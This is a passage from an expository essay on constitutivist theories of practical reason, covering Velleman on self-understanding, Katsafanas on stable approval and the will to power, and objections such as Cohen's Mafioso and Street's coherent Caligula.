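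Velleman bases his account of reasons on this. A reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which it would make sense, and a reason against is one that would make it harder to understand. Dancy doesn't need shoes, for example, which is a reason against buying them. Velleman uses "make sense" as a scientist might, to mean "be something one can explain". If he meant only "be supported by reasons", his account would be circular.

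### Desires, reasons and a good cry

For Velleman, the drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive, which affects how a person acts from her other motives. His view doesn't imply that people want self-understanding more than they want ordinary things such as coffee. *How We Get Along* (2009) opens with someone sobbing uncontrollably, who then regains control of herself and settles down to have a good cry. Her grief makes her cry throughout, but according to Velleman, she becomes aware of her grief and comes to see crying as what it makes sense to do. If she couldn't think of anything to cry about, her tears would taper off. The drive towards self-understanding can reinforce her grief or oppose it, but it can't replace it.

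The father's desire to save the glass works in the same way. It helps move his hand both when he catches the glass by reflex, for no reason, and when he catches it deliberately. In the deliberate catch, he also recognises that he wants to save the glass, and for Velleman this recognition is his reason. Together with his belief that putting out a hand would save the glass, it lets him understand what he is about to do.

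Phil Clark doubts that such cases reveal any aim that all agents share. When he cooks shrimp Alfredo, he may want to understand only what he is doing with that dish, and other people will want to understand other things. Velleman answers that an aim tied to one dish couldn't help anyone choose between dishes, so before Clark decides what to cook, he must already aim to do whichever thing makes more sense. Velleman adds that people aim to do things only if those things make sense, but still need some other motive for doing them, so the aim doesn't send them looking for intelligible things to do.

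This account has the advantage of covering reasons that have little to do with means and ends. In two of Velleman's examples, a woman says she is whistling because she is happy, and a man says he is turning down a glass of wine because he is a non-drinker. Velleman thinks philosophers can force some, but not all, of these answers into the form of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He is right that nobody whistles as a means to being happy. It is less clear that happiness *justifies* whistling. Velleman points out that Parkinson's disease can be the reason why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble, and "because I'm happy" could be the same sort of explanation.

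Velleman also measures value by intelligibility. Something is funny, for example, if it makes sense to laugh at it. Justin D'Arms imagines a man who laughs at a feeble joke partly because he is attracted to the woman telling it, and who knows this about himself. His laughter makes sense, but the joke still isn't funny. Velleman accepts D'Arms's proposed fix. People learn how drink, high spirits and the like affect their responses in general, and a joke is funny only if laughing at it still makes sense after they have discounted such effects.

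A harder question is why the drive towards self-understanding should have any authority. Silverstein objects that if the drive is just a motive, the supposed force of reasons is only the push that the motive gives. In 2004 Velleman conceded part of this. Borrowing from Nishiten Shah's work on belief, he suggested that people also adopt making sense as a norm, endorsing what they were already inclined to do. Adopting the norm helps them to understand themselves, because people who know what they stand for find their own conduct easier to understand. But he admits that many philosophers see no connection between doing what one can explain and doing what is correct. As agents, they have presumably been trying to make sense of themselves without accepting it as a norm.

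### The improvising actor

In *How We Get Along*, Velleman develops the theory by comparing agents to improvising actors. An improvising actor has no script, so she does what would make sense for her character, given the character's wants, values and habits. If she plays herself, she does what makes sense for someone with her own real feelings and circumstances. Velleman thinks people do this whenever they act for reasons. They are also their own audience, and they want to understand the performance they are giving.

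Velleman and Korsgaard both think that an agent has to overcome divisions within herself, but Velleman, in *How We Get Along*, describes a properly unified agent as an improviser who knowingly portrays herself, for herself. The performance has to be honest, so she can act in character by expressing traits she already has or by growing into traits she has begun to show, but not by pretending.

One reviewer of *How We Get Along* thinks its theatre analogy "rings false throughout". Tamar Schapiro objects that audiences go to the theatre more for aesthetic pleasure than for understanding. Velleman agrees that the analogy is imperfect, but points out that audiences can't lose themselves in a story if they can't make sense of the characters.

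Schapiro also worries that Velleman's agents are too absorbed in themselves. Schafer, in *Constitutivism about Reasons*, raises a related worry about both Velleman and Korsgaard, which is that people deciding what to do usually look outwards. A mother deciding whether to call a doctor thinks about her child's temperature, and rarely about whether calling would be in character. Schafer therefore proposes that practical reflection aims primarily at understanding what is to be done, rather than at understanding oneself. Velleman replies to Schapiro that the drive towards self-understanding operates largely unconsciously, and that practical reasoning is only the small, conscious part of it. Schafer allows that the experience of reflecting might mislead us about its function, so the mother's attention to her child's temperature doesn't refute Velleman, but it does mean that he needs evidence other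 than introspection.

Velleman cites findings in social psychology as evidence that people have a strong motive to bring their behaviour and their picture of themselves into line. Experimenters have induced people to say things they didn't believe, and found that they came to believe them. People led to think that they are feeling a certain emotion tend to behave as if they were. At most, these results show that human beings have such a motive. The constitutivist claim is that nothing could act without it, and experiments on human subjects can't establish that.

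### How making sense favours morality

Improvising actors also have to make sense to one another, because what makes sense for one to do depends on what the others are doing. If a shopkeeper took a customer's money and burst into song, the customer wouldn't know what to do next. Velleman suggests that people solve this problem by developing shared scenarios, such as buying and selling, on which each can improvise. Together these scenarios make up a way of life. He argues that the demands of improvising together give this way of life the form of a morality.

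Promising is a scenario of this kind. Ruth has planned her wedding music around Maya's promise, and if Maya goes off to play the solo, she will have to explain to Ruth, and to herself as Ruth's friend, what she thought she was doing when she promised. That gives her some reason to keep her word, but it may not be decisive, since Ruth might understand that Maya put her career first. Velleman therefore claims in *How We Get Along* only that practical reasoning is "pro-moral", meaning that it provides rational grounds for morality but no rational guarantee of it. He calls this view a "Kinda Kantian metaethics".

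People's reliance on shared scenarios isn't enough to support even this modest claim. Masters and servants can know their parts by heart, and a servant who asked to be treated as an equal might bewilder everybody. Velleman would have to show that moral ways of life are easier to understand than unjust ones. His demand for honesty helps a little, because many unjust arrangements depend on pretence, as when an overseer claims to have his workers' interests at heart. But that demand doesn't count against an overseer who is openly brutal.

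Cruelty raises the same difficulty in a single person. Dancy asks why a victim's screams don't give a torturer a reason to continue, since he learns from them exactly what he is doing. Velleman answers that the torturer learns only what effects he is having, whereas a reason has to help explain *why* he is doing it. This answers Dancy's version, but suppose the torturer knows that he is cruel and enjoys other people's pain. Then he can explain his action very well, and if he turned kind overnight, neither he nor anyone who knew him would understand the change.

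Velleman need not conclude that such a man should stay as he is. *Theory* (Velleman 2015) describes practical reasoning as trial and error, in which people keep trying out clearer and more coherent ways of living. The torturer might find that his cruelty is hard to reconcile with his love for his children, and that a gentler life would make more sense as a whole. This depends on his already having something gentler in him. Similarly, Allen had every motive for murdering his uncle, and on Velleman's theory he has a strong reason to spare him only if the murder would fit badly with the rest of his life, or with the life he shares with other people.

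## Katsafanas on approval that survives knowledge of one's motives

Suppose Maya sees Ruth at a party and goes home early. She may be snubbing Ruth on purpose because she has decided that the friendship is over. Or she may be anxious about meeting Ruth without realizing it. Then she thinks she is leaving because the party is dull and she has a rehearsal in the morning, but her anxiety has made the party seem duller and the rehearsal more pressing. In both cases Maya thinks about whether to stay, decides to leave, and does so, but leaving seems to be fully her own doing only in the first case.

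Velleman could say that the anxious Maya misunderstands what she is doing, whereas Katsafanas asks whether she would still approve of it if she understood it better. He presented a version of constitutivism inspired by Friedrich Nietzsche in *Deriving ethics from action* (2011) and developed it in the book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). He argues that action aims at "agential activity", his term for whatever an agent herself contributes to producing her action.

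### Why deliberating is not enough

Katsafanas finds in Kant and John Locke the view that a person who reflects on her motives suspends their influence, so that they can incline her towards an action without making her perform it. The anxious Maya is a problem for this view because she did reflect. According to Katsafanas's diagnosis, which Ferrero (2015) summarises in a book review in *Ethics*, reflection may stop motives from determining what a person does, but there is empirical evidence that it can't stop them from influencing her deliberation. Maya might resist an urge to run for the door, but her anxiety could still affect which considerations came to mind and how much they seemed to matter.

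In *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency* (2011), Katsafanas complains that philosophers have failed to distinguish several claims about activity, including the claim that choices cause actions and the claim that motives do not determine choices. Maya's choice caused her to leave, but it doesn't follow that she chose independently of her anxiety.

### The two conditions

Katsafanas therefore defines activity by how well an agent's approval would hold up if she knew more. An agent is active in doing something if:

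- (i) she approves of doing it, and
- (ii) further knowledge of the motives that figure in its etiology (its causal history) would not undermine her approval.

Katsafanas says an action is in equilibrium if the agent approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. If she approves now but would stop approving once she knew more, the action is in disequilibrium.

Maya meets the first condition in both cases. Whether the anxious Maya meets the second depends on how she would react to finding out about her anxiety. If she would think that she ought to have stayed and talked to Ruth, her approval would not survive, and she was to that extent passive. If she would still think that leaving was right, because she did need the sleep, then she was active, since an unnoticed motive such as her anxiety doesn't by itself make an action passive.

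The second condition is counterfactual: it concerns what would happen if Maya learned more, even if she never does. If Katsafanas required actual knowledge, hardly anyone would be active, because people seldom know everything that moved them. But the anxious Maya would be just as active as the Maya who spurns Ruth if he required only approval.

The condition also covers only knowledge of motives. If Maya stops approving of her early departure when she hears that a pianist she admires arrived at ten, this doesn't count as undermining, since she has learned nothing about why she left. And the condition concerns what she would approve of, not what she ought to approve of.

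Harry Frankfurt, whose example of the mother and the adoption papers raised a problem for Korsgaard's argument, offered an influential alternative. In its original form, his view is roughly that a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order desire to be moved by it. An addict who hates his craving acts on a desire that is not his own in this sense. Katsafanas instead requires the agent to endorse her action rather than the desire behind it, and he doesn't treat her present attitudes as decisive. The anxious Maya might well want to be moved by her concern for her sleep, but that higher-order desire might come from her anxiety too. Katsafanas's test can reveal this because it covers the motives that influenced her deliberation.

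Tubert (2014), reviewing *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, calls the account broadly compatibilist. Even if Maya's motives completely determine what she does, she is still active as long as she would still approve of her action after learning about them.

### What a deliberating agent takes for granted

Katsafanas also has to show that people who deliberate already aim at activity. Katsafanas sketches the argument in *Constitutivism*, and it runs roughly as follows:

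1. A deliberating agent takes the outcome of her deliberation to settle what she will do.
2. This involves judging one option preferable to the others.
3. Judging it preferable involves seeking to approve of what she does.
4. Seeking to approve of it involves seeking an approval that would remain stable if she learned more about the motives that influenced her deliberation.
5. So anyone who acts on deliberation aims at agential activity.

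The first three steps begin in a Kantian way, by describing how things look to someone making up her mind. Maya can't decide whether to leave by predicting what her anxiety will make her do. She has to treat the question as open and herself as the one who will answer it. The fourth step also relies on psychology. If reflection suspended the influence of her motives, Maya's approval would be safe from discoveries about their effect on her deliberation, because there would be none to make. But reflection can't suspend that influence, so she may believe that she has settled the question when her anxiety has largely determined her answer.

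The fourth step is partly right. If Maya learned what her anxiety had done, she would have a reason to doubt her conclusion, and she can hardly rely on her deliberation without caring about that. It is less clear that she *aims* at stable approval. She may just take it for granted, as she takes it for granted that the floor will hold when she walks to the door, without trying to make it hold.

In another review titled *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Silk (2013) notes that Katsafanas often slides between talk of aims and talk of commitments. Silk makes the complaint about a later step in the theory, but it applies here too. Maya may never have pursued the survival of her approval and still be committed to thinking that it would survive, in the sense that she would have to reconsider if it didn't. Katsafanas could settle for such a commitment, but he would then need a new bridging premise,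 because Success derives reasons only from aims.

The argument also covers only some actions. In the 2013 book Katsafanas claims that every episode of action aims at agential activity, but people chew gum and scratch their ears without deliberating. Ferrero describes activity as an aim of reflective action. On that reading, activity could be a constitutive aim of deliberate action but not of action in general, since Katsafanas defines a constitutive aim of action as one that every action has. This restriction may not weaken his view much, because only someone who can reflect will ask what she has reason to do.

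### Complacency, changing values and manipulation

Some complacent people would approve of anything they had done, however much spite or cowardice they discovered behind it. Such a person meets both conditions with every action, but it is hard to believe that this makes them more active than Maya, who might be ashamed of herself.

One critic of Katsafanas who prefers a constitutivism built on beliefs and desires describes a stranger case, a man who observes his own thoughts and desires as though they were merely happening inside him and feels in their grip. He approves of what he does and would still approve however much he learned. If his motives had been different, he would have done something else simply because those motives would have moved him, not because he thought it better.

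Katsafanas could reply that neither man really approves, because failing to object to an action is different from approving of it, and genuine approval would have to be sensitive to what one learns. That seems right, but the theory then depends heavily on what approval is, and Silk says that Katsafanas needs to explain this further.

The same critic imagines a mugger who shoots at a man's head and misses, but hits him when the bullet ricochets. The mugger's approval would survive anything he learned about his motives, so he counts as active on Katsafanas's account, although he hit the man by luck. Katsafanas can answer that he is defining the agent's part in producing an action, not her control over its results. The mugger was fully active in shooting at the man, whether or not he controlled where the bullet went. But Katsafanas would then have to narrow his term, which he says covers agential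 control and guidance, among other things.

The critic's deeper objection is that people approve of actions in light of their values, and that values are too fickle to mark what an agent contributes. Consider a man who values frankness on Monday and tells a colleague exactly what he thinks of her work. By Tuesday he values tact and is horrified by what he said. The definition can still count him as active, because he lost his approval by changing his values, not by learning about his motives. But suppose he then learns that he spoke partly out of envy, which bothers him now but wouldn't have on Monday. Katsafanas has to say which day's values count. The natural choice is the values the man had when he acted, but then the man could be fully active in everything he does while his values change from day to day. Korsgaard would fault his lack of unity over time, but Katsafanas's two conditions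 don't require such unity.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Silk mentions Susan Wolf's character JoJo, who wholeheartedly endorses the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Suppose JoJo learned exactly how his father had shaped his motives, and felt grateful for his upbringing. His approval of his own cruelty would be stable, but his father would have produced both the cruelty and the approval. It wouldn't help much to require that approval also survive knowledge of where one's values came from, because a thorough manipulator would also make his victims content with how they got their values.

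Katsafanas could accept this result. Parents who teach a child to value honesty also give her the values by which she will later approve of telling the truth, and few people would call her passive when she tells it. His test would still detect less thorough manipulation. A man who gives his savings to a preacher, but would be furious to learn that he did so out of loneliness the preacher had encouraged, is not fully active in giving them.

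The critic thinks all such replies get the order of explanation backwards. Katsafanas wants approval to identify the agent's own contribution, but it can do so only if she already controls the values behind it. He might answer that agents can assess those values by the second constitutive aim, overcoming resistance. The critic points to religious ascetics, whose values, according to Katsafanas, conflict with that aim. If being active required values that passed this further test, successful ascetics would be passive, although they seem to have remarkable control over themselves. And a thirsty person who drinks a glass of water hardly needs to assess her values.

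The critic uses these cases to argue against the claim that having stable approval is all there is to being active, and leaves open the weaker claim that people might aim at such approval. JoJo and the detached observer both have it, but each seems to lack something that the Maya who spurns Ruth has.

### From seeking approval to giving it

Katsafanas also uses this aim to answer people who accept that they can't get rid of some motive but deplore having it, as an ascetic may deplore his desire for comfort. Suppose a motive, F, helps cause every action. Anyone who wants her approval to survive knowledge of her motives will then have to approve of actions that F helped cause. Katsafanas concludes that she is committed to not letting F's presence undermine her approval.

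The book's version of this argument concludes that the agent must endorse F itself, and Silk finds several gaps in it. A person can approve of an action without approving of what caused it. Nietzsche's ideal of *amor fati*, or love of one's fate, might lead someone to affirm an action he performed out of resentment while still rejecting the resentment. Katsafanas could make the weaker claim that F must not undermine the agent's approval of the action, but then the agent could still deplore F.

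Silk also points out that someone who aims at whatever fits a general description doesn't automatically aim at the particular thing that fits it. If someone aims to help the neediest person in the world, and that person is his arch-enemy Bert, it isn't obvious that he aims to help Bert. Similarly, if anxiety moved Maya, she might aim to approve of whatever moved her without aiming to approve of anxiety.

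Both Silk and Ferrero add that a person can aim at stable approval and fail to achieve it. Ferrero has in mind a pessimist like Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that all action involves ceaseless striving, which makes people suffer. Such a pessimist might see that F has a part in everything she does and still repudiate it. She would then fail to be fully active whenever she acted. She would be miserable, but that doesn't show that she is wrong about F. Katsafanas can't reply that her aim guarantees her approval, because constitutivists themselves distinguish having an aim from achieving it to explain how people can act badly.

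Even someone who achieved stable approval would have learned little about what to do. Ferrero explains that the aim is only a structural constraint, because it supplies no standard for deciding which motives to approve of. It counts against actions that a person approves of only because she doesn't know what moved her. But Allen could murder his uncle for an inheritance, learn everything about his own greed, and approve of the murder as firmly as before. Another nephew could spare his uncle out of affection, and his approval could be just as stable. Both would fully achieve the aim, so Katsafanas turns to the second aim, overcoming resistance, for more substantial guidance.

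## Katsafanas on power as a second aim of action

Maya could learn an easy piece in an afternoon, but she spends a month on a concerto that she can barely play. On Katsafanas's view, she wants the difficulty as well as the performance, and doesn't simply put up with the work. He claims that in every action people aim at some end and also at meeting and overcoming resistance as they pursue it. Following Nietzsche, he calls this second aim power. He says that he himself aims to write a chapter in a way that gives him difficulties to overcome.

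Power in this sense means overcoming resistance, rather than controlling other people or possessing resources, which is what writers on AI usually mean when they worry that a system might seek power. Maya overcomes a good deal of resistance alone in her practice room, while a woman who inherits a company gains control and resources but overcomes almost none.

Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, reports two qualifications from Katsafanas's 2013 book that make the claim less strange. People need not be aware of this aim, and they seek only resistance that is part of what they are doing, in amounts that suit them. The claim therefore doesn't imply that people want to cut off a limb to make everyday life harder. A reviewer of Katsafanas's later book *The Nietzschean Self* still calls the claim "rather incredible".

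### Drives and their objects

The argument starts from Nietzsche's idea of a drive, a lasting disposition to engage in some kind of activity. In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, Katsafanas (2013) adds that a drive affects how a person evaluates things, as hunger makes food look better.

Every drive has an aim, which is a form of activity, and an object, which is whatever gives the person an occasion for that activity. The sex drive aims at sexual activity and may take a particular person as its object for a while. A creative drive aims at creating, and its object might be a painting or a piece of music. If Maya wants a cup of tea, drinking one satisfies her desire. But if she has a drive to make music, no performance will satisfy it for good, and once she has mastered a concerto she will look for something else to play.

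Katsafanas builds his argument on this difference:

1. A drive disposes a person to engage in a form of activity, and its objects are only occasions for that activity.
2. So when a drive moves someone, she keeps seeking new objects for the activity.
3. In seeking new objects, she seeks new resistance to overcome.
4. Drives motivate all human actions.
5. So all human actions aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.

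As Robertson explains, the will to power describes the form an action takes when any drive motivates it. It is therefore not one more drive alongside hunger and sex.

Step 3 is plausible for music. Playing the violin consists partly in getting control of difficult passages, and a machine that played the concerto for her would not satisfy Maya's drive. But hunger also returns every day, and most hungry people would rather find dinner on the table than hunt for it. They seek a new object each time without seeking resistance from it. Andrew Huddleston's *Normativity and the Will to Power* gives the example of a pilot who has to fly through clouds to reach his destination but isn't aiming at the clouds.

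### Research on challenge

In the 2013 book, Katsafanas also cites psychological evidence that people are most satisfied when a task challenges them without exceeding their abilities. By contrast, he thinks reaching a goal never brings lasting satisfaction. If he is right on both points, perhaps people want the struggle as well as the success.

The best-known research of this kind is Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on "flow", the state of being completely absorbed in a demanding activity, which drew on people's own descriptions of the experience. According to *The Man Who Found the Flow*, a profile in the magazine Lion's Roar, these people included elderly Korean women, teenage members of Japanese motorcycle gangs, Navajo shepherds, surgeons and assembly-line workers in Chicago. They described joy, deep concentration and a heightened sense of mastery in nearly the same words. Csikszentmihalyi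 concluded that flow comes when people stretch their abilities to the limit in pursuit of a worthwhile goal. He thought that almost any activity, even mowing the lawn, could produce it if the person found a challenge in it.

Because people with such different lives all report enjoying challenge, it is hard to dismiss that enjoyment as peculiar to one culture. But they were describing some of their best moments, and we can't infer from those what they aim at the rest of the time. People also don't always aim at what they enjoy most. For example, a woman might go to a party only to please a friend and have the best evening of her year.

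*Autotelic Personality*, a chapter on flow research, describes a type of person who tends to get into situations that produce flow, and who is better than others at starting and sustaining it. Katsafanas could say that everyone seeks challenge and that some people are better at finding it. The research fits that view equally as well as the view that some people care about challenge much more than others do.

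The critic who prefers a constitutivism built on beliefs and desires also argues that people may find a long struggle satisfying because it gradually fulfils desires that are hard to fulfil. If so, the evidence doesn't favour drives over desires. Either way, the evidence concerns only some activities, whereas Katsafanas needs a claim about all of them.

### Sipping iced tea

Many actions seem to aim at ease. Huddleston is very short-sighted, and he leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he can find them in the morning. He doesn't want the challenge of hunting for them, or of fixing a broken coffee machine. Later he may seek resistance by turning up the rowing machine at the gym or playing squash against someone he can't easily beat. He accepts that people often seek resistance, sometimes where one would least expect it, but he thinks that someone sipping iced tea on a porch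 is also acting and isn't seeking any.

In one of his two replies, Katsafanas considers a man who loafs on the couch watching a lowbrow sitcom. He says the man does overcome some resistance, since he has to follow the programme, hold himself up and resist the desire to do something else. But the man might well be glad to have less resistance. Silk imagines him lying down with his head at the perfect angle to the screen, content to let his thoughts wander. The critic who prefers desires points out that a shelf also resists a force when it holds up a book. The presence of resistance therefore can't by itself show that anyone aims at it.

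Katsafanas also replies that a small action may be part of a larger one. Nobody moves a pen across a page for the sake of the difficulty, but the movement is part of writing a paper, and writers often want an intellectual challenge. Silk objects that this makes the conclusion too easy to reach. Living one's life is a very large action, and presumably everybody wants to overcome something in the course of it. If every part of an action that aims at power also aims at power, then every action, including pouring the iced tea, aims at power.

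Even where people do seek power, they may be seeking a kind other than overcoming resistance. Huddleston distinguishes overcoming resistance from having the capacities to achieve one's goals, and from having achieved them and feeling that one has. Maya might want to be able to play anything, or to have triumphed at the concert, while regretting the months of practice. Katsafanas would have to show that she wants the practice too.

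Katsafanas claims that drives lie behind all actions. Nearly everyone accepts that desires sometimes move people to act, and a critic can object that there is no need to add drives if desires explain the same behaviour. A fan may want to watch Tottenham Hotspur play football because of where he grew up and who his friends are, without any underlying drive that he expresses by watching football. Katsafanas answers that drives generate desires. Some surely do, since hunger produces a desire for whatever food is nearby. But he needs all desires to come from drives, and if even one action comes from a desire that doesn't, power is not a constitutive aim of action. One can always describe a drive behind a desire with enough ingenuity, just as one can always describe a selfish motive behind a kind act. Robertson therefore worries that nothing could count as evidence against the claim, although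 Katsafanas presents it as empirical.

### Testing values against power

If Katsafanas is right that everyone seeks resistance, then Success, the premise that aims give reasons, implies that everyone has some reason to do what offers resistance. People also have reasons that come from their other values, which Katsafanas does not derive from power. For example, Maya has a reason to play at Ruth's wedding because she values their friendship.

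Power, however, also serves as a test of those other values. If two ordinary values conflict, a person can give up either one or find a compromise, but Katsafanas says that she should reject any value that conflicts with power. She then decides what to do based on power and her remaining values. A value conflicts with power if holding it means seeing reasons to do things that power gives her reasons not to do, or if acting on it would leave her less able to seek and overcome resistance later.

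Katsafanas lists the absence of suffering among the values that Nietzsche opposed. If Maya held this value, she would see the frustration of practising as a reason to stop. Power gives her a reason to continue, because the difficulty that frustrates her is also what she is trying to overcome. The value conflicts with power by his definition, and she should give it up. She need not welcome every pain, and could still want to be rid of a migraine, which only keeps her from practising.

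To justify this special role, Katsafanas takes his argument about a motive present in every action and applies it to the search for resistance. He argues that if Maya thinks struggle is always bad, her approval of what she does won't survive learning about this motive, so she is committed to rejecting values that condemn the will to power. The gaps in that argument remain, since she could approve of practising and still wish that she didn't need the struggle.

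Even if she does approve of seeking resistance, it is unclear how much she should seek. Katsafanas says that someone who approves of an aim cannot justifiably decline to fulfil it as far as possible, but Silk points out that one can approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible.

Katsafanas also argues from a comparison between a life of loafing and a life of working on philosophical problems. A tired philosopher may have most reason to watch television on a particular evening. But over the years, power gives him a reason against every evening of loafing and for every evening of work, while his other motives favour loafing only some of the time. The reasons from power add up because they are always present, even if each is no weightier than any other reason.

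Robertson finds this sum unconvincing. To deal with the sitcom, Katsafanas had to say that even loafing overcomes some resistance, so power also gives a reason for each evening on the couch. Counting reasons also works only if they all weigh the same, but a reason to help someone in desperate need is surely stronger than a reason to finish a game of chess. Katsafanas might do better to say that the more resistance an action offers, the stronger the reason for it. Silk's discussion of aims that come in degrees suggests a model for this. A horror film aims to be scary, and the scarier it is the better, but it doesn't have to aim at being as scary as possible. This model would not settle how much weight resistance has compared with the other things a person values.

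The test itself also needs repair. Katsafanas allows other values to outweigh power in particular cases. Self-preservation gives a person an overriding reason not to put her hand in a fire, even if power gives her some reason to put it there. Silk objects that self-preservation then conflicts with power by Katsafanas's own definition, so she should reject it, and a value she should reject can't outweigh anything. Silk proposes that a value should count as conflicting with power only if the two clash in enough circumstances. She could then keep self-preservation despite occasional clashes like the fire, though Katsafanas would have to say how many clashes are enough to reject a value.

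### A killer who likes a challenge

Robertson imagines Fred, a serial killer who values little except killing and who would approve of his crimes however much he learned about himself. Killing people for years without getting caught involves overcoming much resistance. So Fred satisfies both of Katsafanas's aims, and he may have more reason to go on killing than to do anything else.

Robertson rejects the reply that Fred will probably end up in prison, where he will have fewer challenges. He says that Fred might be unlikely to get caught, and that a violent man would find plenty of resistance in prison. Katsafanas says that his theory is better at correcting values people already have than at telling them how to begin, and that it can condemn people like Fred because what they do conflicts with what the rest of us value. That conflict gives Fred no reason to stop, though it gives the rest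 of us reasons to stop him.

Huddleston thinks cases like this show how little the theory explains about value. He also gives a harmless example, in which someone can either enter a contest to eat as many hot chicken wings as possible or talk to an old friend over Skype. The contest offers more resistance, but the person should probably talk to the friend. Katsafanas can agree, because he says reasons from power can be outweighed. But according to Huddleston, Katsafanas then has no account of where the stronger reasons get their force, so his theory is not a real rival to theories that try to explain all reasons.

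Katsafanas's answer is that he never meant constitutive aims to be the only source of reasons. He is willing to combine them with a Humean account, on which a person's other motives also give her reasons, and he thinks a theory that yields some inescapable reasons is already worth having. This position is coherent, but it means that the reason to call one's friend comes from caring about her, and someone who didn't care would have only the reason to eat chicken wings.

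### Human motivation and action as such

A chess player has to aim at checkmate because of what chess is, but if people always seek resistance, it is because of how human motivation works. Katsafanas says that his claim rests on "a fact about human motivation", which is that people are moved by drives as well as by desires for particular things. Even if he is right about human beings, it doesn't follow that anything that acts must seek resistance.

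Huddleston asks what Katsafanas would say about creatures in other possible worlds that pursue goals, represent them to themselves and guide their behaviour by them, but do not seek resistance. These creatures seem to be acting. Katsafanas could deny that they are, but he would then need an account of action that rules them out for some independent reason, and he wants to begin from an account that nearly everyone could accept.

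Katsafanas could instead limit his claim to human action. His argument needs only an aim that is always present, so power could still give every human a reason. But the reason would no longer follow from what it is to act, and it would disappear if human psychology changed enough.

Katsafanas might try to show that any agent with lasting projects has to keep overcoming resistance. That is probably true of any agent with limited abilities, but such an agent might overcome resistance only as a means and be glad to do without it. Huddleston mentions an omnipotent being who immediately gets whatever it wishes for. It never overcomes resistance, so it has no power on Katsafanas's definition, yet it seems able to act.

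## Whether formal aims yield any substantive ends

If only human beings seek resistance, power can't be a constitutive aim of action as such. The other proposed aims were unity, self-understanding and stable approval, and these seem to determine very little about what to pursue. Allen could still approve of murdering his uncle after everything he learned about his greed. He could also commit the murder on a settled principle and fully understand why he was doing it. Many critics suspect that any aim shared by every agent would be just as permissive.

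An aim is formal if it concerns how an agent holds and pursues its ends, whatever they are. A substantive end is some particular thing to pursue, such as relieving pain or causing it. The emptiness objection runs as follows:

1. A constitutive aim must belong to every agent.
2. Agents pursue ends of every kind, including opposed ones, so an aim that belongs to all of them must be formal.
3. A formal aim is compatible with almost any set of ends.
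4. So a constitutive aim excludes no substantive end.

G. W. F. Hegel made a similar charge against Kant. Kant imagined a man holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. If everyone in this position kept the money, Kant argued, nobody would make deposits, so the man's maxim could not be a universal law. Hegel answered that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. The test rules out keeping the money only if we already think property ought to exist.

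The general argument does not show that formal aims yield no substantive ends, because agents with opposed ends might still share one, just as cautious and reckless chess players all want checkmate. A formal aim that is compatible with *almost* any set of ends may exclude a few. It may also count against an end without excluding it, and Velleman claims no more than this when he says that self-understanding favours morality. The objection is more persuasive when critics describe someone who seems to meet every formal requirement and still does terrible things.

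### Cohen's Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, described an idealised Mafioso who doesn't believe in treating others as he would like them to treat him. He sees no reason to relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or to keep a promise just because he made it. He lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters as much to him as morality does to most people. Suppose his boss orders him to burn down a shop whose owner he has known since childhood. He hates the idea and is tempted to run away, but he steels himself and does it because he couldn't live with himself if he disobeyed.

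A man about to burn down a shop might want to run, but step back from that desire, reject it, and act on a principle that expresses his practical identity. Korsgaard's account of obligation seems to fit him perfectly. If the account requires nothing more, he has an obligation to burn down the shop.

Korsgaard (2010), in *Reply*, accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, since he has endorsed his role and she thinks endorsement is what binds people. But she says he has a deeper obligation to give the role up. In her view, reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the Mafioso asked why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter only because he values his own humanity, and this would commit him to valuing everyone else's.

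This reply fails if the Mafioso's values can support one another without resting on the value of humanity, or if he can value his own humanity without caring about the shopkeeper's, because further reflection then won't change his values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter version of Korsgaard's answer, on which the Mafioso fails as a rational agent because he can't justify his conduct on universal principles. But his code may be universal, since he might expect rival gangs to live by strength and honour too, and despise them if they didn't.

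Philosophers also disagree about how much Korsgaard has conceded. Velleman reads her view as "concessive", roughly because it allows a person with a bad enough identity to have a genuine reason to do wrong. *Deep Reflection* defends her as an orthodox Kantian and argues that Velleman has confused her theory of practical identity with his own view of agency. Even if the defence succeeds, she still has to show that the Mafioso's deeper obligation exists.

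Cohen's other complaint concerns much more ordinary people. Korsgaard says that an obligation always takes the form of a reaction against a threatened loss of identity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Downing, Cohen calls this a huge exaggeration. He could give nothing to dying people far away, feel bad about it, and still be himself. He might even think, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". If he is right, a person's identity can survive wrongdoing that she recognises, so the need to preserve that identity gives her no reason to stop.

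### Street and the coherent Caligula

The Mafioso might still be inconsistent. He may love his children, or feel pity he has trained himself to ignore, and Korsgaard could try to build on that. Street's coherent Caligula, a case she takes from Allan Gibbard, has no such inconsistency. He has all the relevant facts and doesn't secretly admire kindness. He values other things only so far as they help him hurt people, so none of his other values conflict with his cruelty.

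Street accepts that he has reason to torture people because she thinks a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows, logically or instrumentally, from that person's practical point of view, the standpoint of somebody who values things. She wants to describe this standpoint without assuming that any particular thing is valuable. As Katsafanas explains, she defines valuing as taking oneself to have a reason, and distinguishes it from mere desire. If Maya values her friendship with Ruth and is fully aware that keeping it requires an apology, she must also value apologising. Valuing involves a wide range of emotions, so Maya may feel guilty as well as want to see Ruth again. It also has a more complicated structure than desire, because Maya experiences particular things, such as Ruth's disappointment, as calling for particular responses.

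No particular values follow from this description. A person's reasons therefore depend on the values she happens to start with and on the facts. People who start with different values may end up agreeing, but the nature of reasons doesn't guarantee it. Street can criticise Caligula for misjudging which of two policies would cause more suffering, but correcting that mistake would only make him more harmful.

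Street doesn't find this relativism alarming. She compares moral commitments to love, which depends on accidents of biography and is no less compelling for that. Michael Bratman objects that love's force is different from its authority. A woman may find it impossible to leave a man who treats her badly and still doubt that she has any good reason to stay. The comparison therefore explains how contingent values can move people, but not why anyone should act on them.

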